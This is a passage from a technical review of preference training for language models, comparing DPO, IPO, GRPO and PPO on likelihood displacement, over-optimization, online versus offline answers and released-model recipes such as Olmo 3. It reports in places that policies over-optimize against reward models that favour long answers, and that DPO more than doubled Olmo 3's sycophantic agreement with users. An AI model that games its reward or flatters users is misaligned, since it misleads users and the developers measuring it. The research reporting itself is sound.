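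If training had lowered the probability of A instead, the other three tokens would all have gained probability. This helps explain why DPO works better when the rejected answers come from the current model, which tends to generate its most likely answers.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and also traced it to rejected answers that were too easy to dismiss. DPO reduces the weight of pairs containing such answers, but often not enough to suppress their large, noisy gradients.

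The preferred answer's probability may fall because the two answers in a pair are too similar, or because the rejected answer is too far from anything the model would write. Both explanations can be right, since a dataset may contain both kinds of pair, but they call for different remedies. Sampling answers from the model reduces squeezing, but the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models being trained and still caused catastrophic displacement.

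### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO over-optimizes much as RLHF does, even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people.

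The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also fitted these curves, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust, especially with IPO.

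A developer can't easily see this happening from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Wills and colleagues caution that accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee better answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that some displacement is normal. If the reference policy has been through SFT on the preferred answers, those answers are roughly what it would write. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then approximately

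−KL( π_ref ‖ π )

which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative otherwise. Almost any training that changes the policy will therefore make the preferred answers less likely on average. In the experiments, win rates improved at first as this average fell, and declined only when it had fallen further. A small drop is no reason to stop training, though the average doesn't reveal which answers are gaining.

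Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization to the many policies that minimize the same loss. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of answers A and B, each answer wins once, and a third answer, C, is never compared. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 49% each and C 2%. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimizes the loss, so a policy that gives them 1% each and C 98% has the same loss as the reference policy. The KL penalty in RLHF would be large for that policy, because it averages over the answers the policy generates, and nearly all of those are now C. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a policy minimizes the DPO loss but generates answers that have zero probability under the reference policy, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

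Real training can end at one of these bad solutions, though it doesn't have to. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. With each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, training moved a substantial share of the network's probability to sequences not in the data.

### Repairs to offline training

Work in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed both problems on newer models, but no fix has clearly proved best. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the trouble to the form of the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes only in the probabilities of answers in the data. The penalty for each answer is proportional to t log t, where t is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. This is smallest when t is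 1/e, or about 0.37, so the penalty favours making both answers less likely. If some answer outside the data has a higher reward than either, which is very likely with only two answers per prompt, the best policy for this objective leaves both with at most 37% of their original probability.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty of (log t)²/2, which is smallest when the probability doesn't change. In the resulting loss, β is divided by t for each answer, so an answer that has lost half its probability gets twice the β. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with each method and measured win rates against the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each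 of the next three with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model, so some of its stability may come from learning little. The experiments also used a β of 0.01, far below the 0.1 to 0.5 of the original DPO experiments, which made over-optimization more likely.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained on UltraFeedback and saw DPO's win rate rise and then drop on every base model they tried. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest didn't select the best version. Their method, PEPO, splits the data into parts, trains a small add-on to the model on each part, and scores an answer by the lowest adjusted probability that any of the resulting models gives it. If two models give an answer adjusted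 probabilities of 30% and 2%, PEPO takes the 2% and then rescales it.

PEPO improved on DPO in models from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, and its win rate levelled off instead of falling. At its best, it beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO with an SFT term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%. But PEPO has to run several models to generate each answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further. Its theoretical guarantee covers only policies that can set each answer's probability independently. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for a real network when nobody knows how the data's answers were generated.

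The SFT term protected refusals in one experiment but made general answers worse in another. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding it to DPO roughly halved both scores on AlpacaEval 2, from 9.4 to 4.3 and from 16.8 to 8.5, perhaps because the term ties the model to preferred answers that are not especially good. The paper's own method, which keeps the difficult pairs, did better than both the SFT term and CHES filtering.

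Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object to discarding pairs. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary preference training for clear pairs. When the reference model gives both answers about the same probability, ComPO makes small random changes to the output layer of the model being trained, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. Unlike the DPO loss, this check takes into account whether each answer's probability rises or falls. ComPO improved on existing direct methods across five model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3.

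### What sampling new answers does and doesn't fix

Online training can discourage an unwanted third answer, because the model soon generates any answer that becomes likely, and a reward model or checker can give it a low score. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows this difference on a task where a model must produce audio settings in a fixed format. Offline DPO with a low β often broke the format, while GRPO followed it every time, even without a KL penalty.

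Reinforcement learning can still reduce the probability of good answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had models write eight answers to each mathematics question, applied one GRPO update, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Some became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. The effect was strongest when the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or right but badly formatted, because GRPO penalizes every token of a failed answer equally, including the correct steps.

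Training only on the correct answers made them much more likely in most cases but lowered average performance by 1.3%. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) similarly suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty only on the tokens that did most to lower the probability of the correct answers, which improved results in models of 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters.

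The problem is more serious for models that use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that the correct answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model became steadily less likely while its reward was still rising. By step 140, about 60% of its failed attempts began with a good search query, and GRPO penalized those queries along with the mistakes that followed. As the model's confidence fell, the gradients grew until training collapsed. A penalty that applies only when an answer loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible, kept training stable. Scores were 45.2% higher than with ordinary GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one, though the collapse had lowered the GRPO scores.

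## What comparisons and released models show

Most comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning change three things at once: the loss, the answers used for training and the source of feedback. PPO trains on answers the model generates during training, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set. DPO uses the labels that came with the pairs, while PPO uses a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, a program that checks each answer. When PPO does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Experiments that try to separate them suggest that training on newly generated answers accounts for most of the advantage and that the choice of loss matters much less.

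### The contests of 2024

Early in 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether researchers had been tuning PPO badly. They gave a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises. The model solved 38.6% of them within five attempts after SFT, but only 18.0% after PPO with a basic setup. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, well above PPO with the basic setup but below PPO with all three changes.

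The table compares well-tuned PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which collects new pairs from the updated model in each round.

| Task and model | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B (reward model's score) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B (safe answers) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
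| APPS, competition level, Code Llama 34B | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO closed about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO on dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's better in 28%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but scored much lower on helpfulness.

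The programming results are the strongest evidence in this literature that PPO and DPO perform differently for reasons other than the judge. On APPS, both methods used the same test cases to decide which programs were right. They still differed in more than the loss, because iterative DPO had only five sampled programs per problem to choose from. When all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, ordinary DPO trained entirely on programs from the dataset, and the resulting model wrote meaningless code. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% on the introductory APPS problems, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

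DPO's results depended heavily on how well the starting model suited the data. A Llama 2 model given SFT on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO. An extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8% but made the answers somewhat less helpful. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that handles images and text. DPO converged slowly on pairs collected for a different family of models, and running SFT on the chosen answers first made training steadier.

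In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more broadly and found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same pairs for PPO's reward model as for DPO. Averaged across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO with every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

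PPO's average gain of 2.3 points over DPO on safety comes almost entirely from one dataset. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, the DPO model scored 67.3 on safety and the PPO model scored 79.4. On the other four datasets, the methods differed by less than a point.

At least among the public datasets of 2024, the choice of data had a far larger effect than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues also trained the model with DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

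### The same loss with fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss, IPO, for both online and offline training. Their models had 770 million parameters, and the four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and the Chatbot Arena comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled the original pairs for offline training and judged the results. In online training, a smaller preference model trained on those labels judged the policy's new answers.

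This arrangement favoured offline training because its labels came directly from the final judge. Tang and colleagues also tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs. Online training still won more comparisons at the same distance from the SFT policy and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

Online training might have done better only because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them. The new model saw the same answers with the same labels, but most of the answers came from a policy unlike itself at that point in training. This hardly improved on offline training on three of the four tasks, though it came close to the online result on the Chatbot Arena task. Light shuffling did no harm,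 so the answers can be slightly out of date.

Better answers in the training pairs didn't close the gap either. When a fully trained online policy wrote both answers in every pair, offline training on those pairs barely improved the SFT model, even with labels from the final judge. Training worked better when the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair. A model apparently learns little from a comparison between two excellent answers if it would never write either.

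The gap also remained on most tasks when the researchers replaced IPO with SFT on the winning answer, and it narrowed only slowly in models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. These results strongly support training on freshly generated answers, but the models were small and of an older design.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

The most informative comparison for current models is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model wrote answers, a judge scored them, and the model trained on the result. After every s updates, the researchers replaced the copy with the latest version of the model. They tried several values of s to vary how recent a version wrote the answers.

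In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers. In online DPO, every update uses answers from the latest model. Semi-online DPO refreshes the model that writes the answers every 5 to 100 updates. Earlier iterative methods usually went through a whole dataset before refreshing the answers.

The researchers compared these with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that does without a value model. For a prompt with N answers, the advantage of answer i is

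A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

where r_i is its reward. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, three of them right, and a right solution earns 1. The average reward is 0.375, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to that number. Online DPO would instead pick one right and one wrong solution at random and train on that pair. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a problem if all eight solutions are right or all are wrong.

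Lanchantin and colleagues used two kinds of task. On mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. On open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Every method, including offline DPO, used the same judge for a given task. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

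| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

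In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates gave the full benefit of online training. With 64 problems in each update, the model could write solutions to 6,400 problems at a time, spread over as many processors as the developer had. In chat, the answers had to be refreshed more often. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them in about 32 updates, and training was too unstable to use when the answers were refreshed every 100 updates.

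The chat results also isolate the effect of freshness better than the mathematics results, because all the DPO runs in chat used the same settings. Online training gained 30.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.4 for offline training. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference policy as well as the answers, while the offline run kept it fixed. Part of their five-point lead on MATH500 may therefore come from a looser limit on how far the policy could move. The researchers updated the reference policy because, when they kept it fixed in online DPO, the model's solutions could become too short to be useful, and accuracy fell.

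Online DPO and GRPO were nearly equal. Their scores on MATH500 differed by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, their order depended on which model was the judge. GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o, while online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0 with an older version of GPT-4. Offline DPO was well behind both with either judge.

Other changes to the loss made just as little difference. Training on every combination of a right and a wrong solution was no better than training on one random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss did not help. Neither did adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, the older remedy for likelihood displacement. The chosen answers in these runs lost little probability, so the term had little to correct. This is some evidence that training on fresh answers reduces displacement, at least when a program can check whether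 they are correct. Experiments on dialogue by He and colleagues also found that online versions of several losses performed about as well as reinforcement learning.

Iterative DPO may have done so badly on APPS because Xu and colleagues often used solutions from the dataset as chosen answers, or because they refreshed the samples less often. Hard programming problems may also need more exploration than one pair per problem provides. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the frequent refreshing that worked here, so the case for treating the two losses as interchangeable is weaker for hard programming than for mathematics and chat.

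Online DPO training suddenly diverged in some runs until the researchers changed an optimizer setting. During mathematics training, the entropy of the model's choices fell sharply with both online DPO and GRPO, and a term meant to prevent this did not work reliably. All these experiments used the same starting model, so the safe interval between refreshes may be quite different for another.

### The judge and the prompts

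The experiments at Meta suggest that the choice of task and judge can matter more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on mathematics, one on chat, and others on both. The chat scores below again come from GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
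| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points, because the reward model could not reliably reward correct solutions. Training on mathematics after chat raised that score to 7 points above its starting value. It also raised the chat scores, perhaps because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming. The larger gain from the opposite order is harder to interpret, because that run used 100,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000.

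The chat scores should be read with some caution. After chat training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Llama's own 70-billion-parameter model scored 43.5. Yet the larger model was far better at mathematics, scoring 67.2 on MATH500. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing the version of each model with the highest length-corrected reward.

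A better reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues compared reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. When the models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, the larger one improved on the SFT model by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO, however, the policy trained with the larger reward model averaged 62.8 and the other 62.2. Most of the remaining advantage was in mathematics, where the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58%.

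The large reward model was more useful when the prompts suited the goal. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, PPO raised the score from 46% to 62%. Unlike training on a fixed set of pairs, online training can use any prompt, even if nobody has compared answers to it. But the reward model has to score answers to those prompts accurately. In a test with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with a large reward model averaged 65.8. When the researchers mixed in more mathematics and programming prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

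### Comparisons from 2026

Li, who tested 20 DPO-style losses and found none reliably better than DPO, also compared offline training with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.0% with one version of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT on the dataset's solutions and 49.1% with DPO. GRPO and DPO both learned from the model's own attempts at the same problems, so the nine-point difference between them reflects the combined effect of the loss and how recently the model generated its answers, though Li attributes it to online training itself.

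That figure depends on one model size and one version of GRPO. Two other versions scored 39.6% and 5.2%, the second because training failed. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO slightly outscored the best GRPO version, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li ran no online methods on the larger models. The nine-point lead also disappeared on harder mathematics problems, which suggests that much of it came from learning to present answers to GSM8K.

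SFT beat DPO by five points at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it improved the starting model by only 0.6 points, while DPO improved it by 8.0. A model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may gain little from imitating the dataset's short solutions, and more from learning which of its own attempts are wrong.

Some small teams also report that reinforcement learning was less practical for them than supervised methods. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a model specialized in statistics whose developers tried several GRPO runs before switching to DPO, which they expected to be more stable.

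### Training recipes of released models

Open developers usually use several of these methods in sequence. The best-documented recipe is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. Tülu 3, an earlier release from the same institute, used the same sequence. In both, the last stage relies mainly on verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer rather than from a model of human preferences.

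Few developers of reasoning models had used preference training before Olmo 3, though Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3, a small open model, as an exception. Other developers mostly treated preference training as a way to make a model pleasant to use, not to improve its reasoning.

To build the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, the developers collected two answers to each of 200,000 prompts. They used the answer from Qwen3 32B as the chosen one and the answer from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one, without having a person or model compare the two. The developers call this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the answers rather than the quality of either.

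Olmo was trained on pairs of answers because further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse. It had apparently learned all it could by imitating them, but they became useful again once each was paired with a bad answer. SPIN uses a similar idea, but its rejected answers come from the model in training. The Olmo result supports the claim that a model can learn things from contrasting demonstrations with worse answers that it can't learn from SFT, but it doesn't show that the model's own answers are the right ones to use for the contrast.

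The next table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Think model after each stage.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
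| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO added 2.2 points on average and improved 11 of the 17 scores. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points, more than half of it from the two tests of following precise instructions. A program can check whether a model followed such instructions, so they suit reinforcement learning well. DPO had produced nearly all of the improvement in programming and most of that in chat before reinforcement learning began.

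Reinforcement learning can also run for longer than DPO. The developers say that DPO needs early stopping, so they tune the size of the preference dataset. For a later release, Olmo 3.1, they extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and performance was still improving when they ran out of computing time.

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, was trained on a larger and more varied set of about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 came from delta learning. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from those of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. Tülu 3 also used a language model to judge answers from various models. Human raters, who judged answers in the original RLHF experiments,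 have little direct part in these pipelines, although the prompts often come from real users.

The same study found that the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users when it shouldn't have, which the benchmark averages don't show. Reinforcement learning did not undo this increase. When the researchers ran the DPO stage separately on each kind of pair, pairs from delta learning produced more of this sycophancy than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. A weak model's answers differ from a strong one's in many ways besides correctness, and DPO doesn't separate the differences the developer meant to reward from the others.

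*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to write logical arguments that a program can check. Adding DPO after SFT mainly made the models more reliable. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions solved almost the same problems at least once. They shared 7,213 solved problems, and the DPO version solved 25 that the SFT version didn't, compared with 8 the other way around. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of correct and verified answers by 4.6 percentage points.

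The newest open recipes mix the stages more freely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model with versions of up to 70 billion parameters, tests offline DPO with and without a length correction, online DPO, and several combinations of offline and online training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that first learns from a larger teacher, then trains on about 18,000 preference pairs with a frozen reference policy, and finally alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. Long runs of reinforcement learning became unstable at the high learning rates used. SFT added new information but disrupted what the model had learned from its own answers, so the developers averaged the model's weights from before and after SFT.

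Zhao and colleagues explain why developers combine methods in this way. Training on other models' answers can teach a policy behaviour that it would hardly ever produce by itself. Training on the policy's own answers corrects the mistakes it actually makes, but only if it produces good answers often enough to reward. SFT and offline DPO can therefore prepare a model for reinforcement learning that would otherwise have few good answers to reward. This preparation isn't strictly necessary, since Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero, a set of research models that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

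The training stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 include neither chain of hindsight nor SPIN. Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used for Claude, is the method most similar to chain of hindsight that is known to be in use at a large laboratory.

### Why recipes are weak evidence about methods

A developer's report describes what worked well enough to release, but it isn't an experiment. The gain from Olmo 3's DPO stage depends on the SFT model that preceded it and on the preference pairs available. Scores after each stage can't show what online DPO or more reinforcement learning would have achieved with the same computing time.

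The order of the stages creates another difficulty, because each stage inherits the effects of the earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which researchers trained each model along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Such experiments are practical with small models and short training runs, but a developer preparing a large release seldom has the computing time to repeat the whole process five times.

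The recipes also come from an unrepresentative group. Developers who publish their data and methods tend to have smaller budgets than the largest laboratories, and offline DPO appeals to them partly because it is cheap. The companies with the strongest closed models publish too little about their loss functions, preference data and training stages for outsiders to tell whether they still use DPO.
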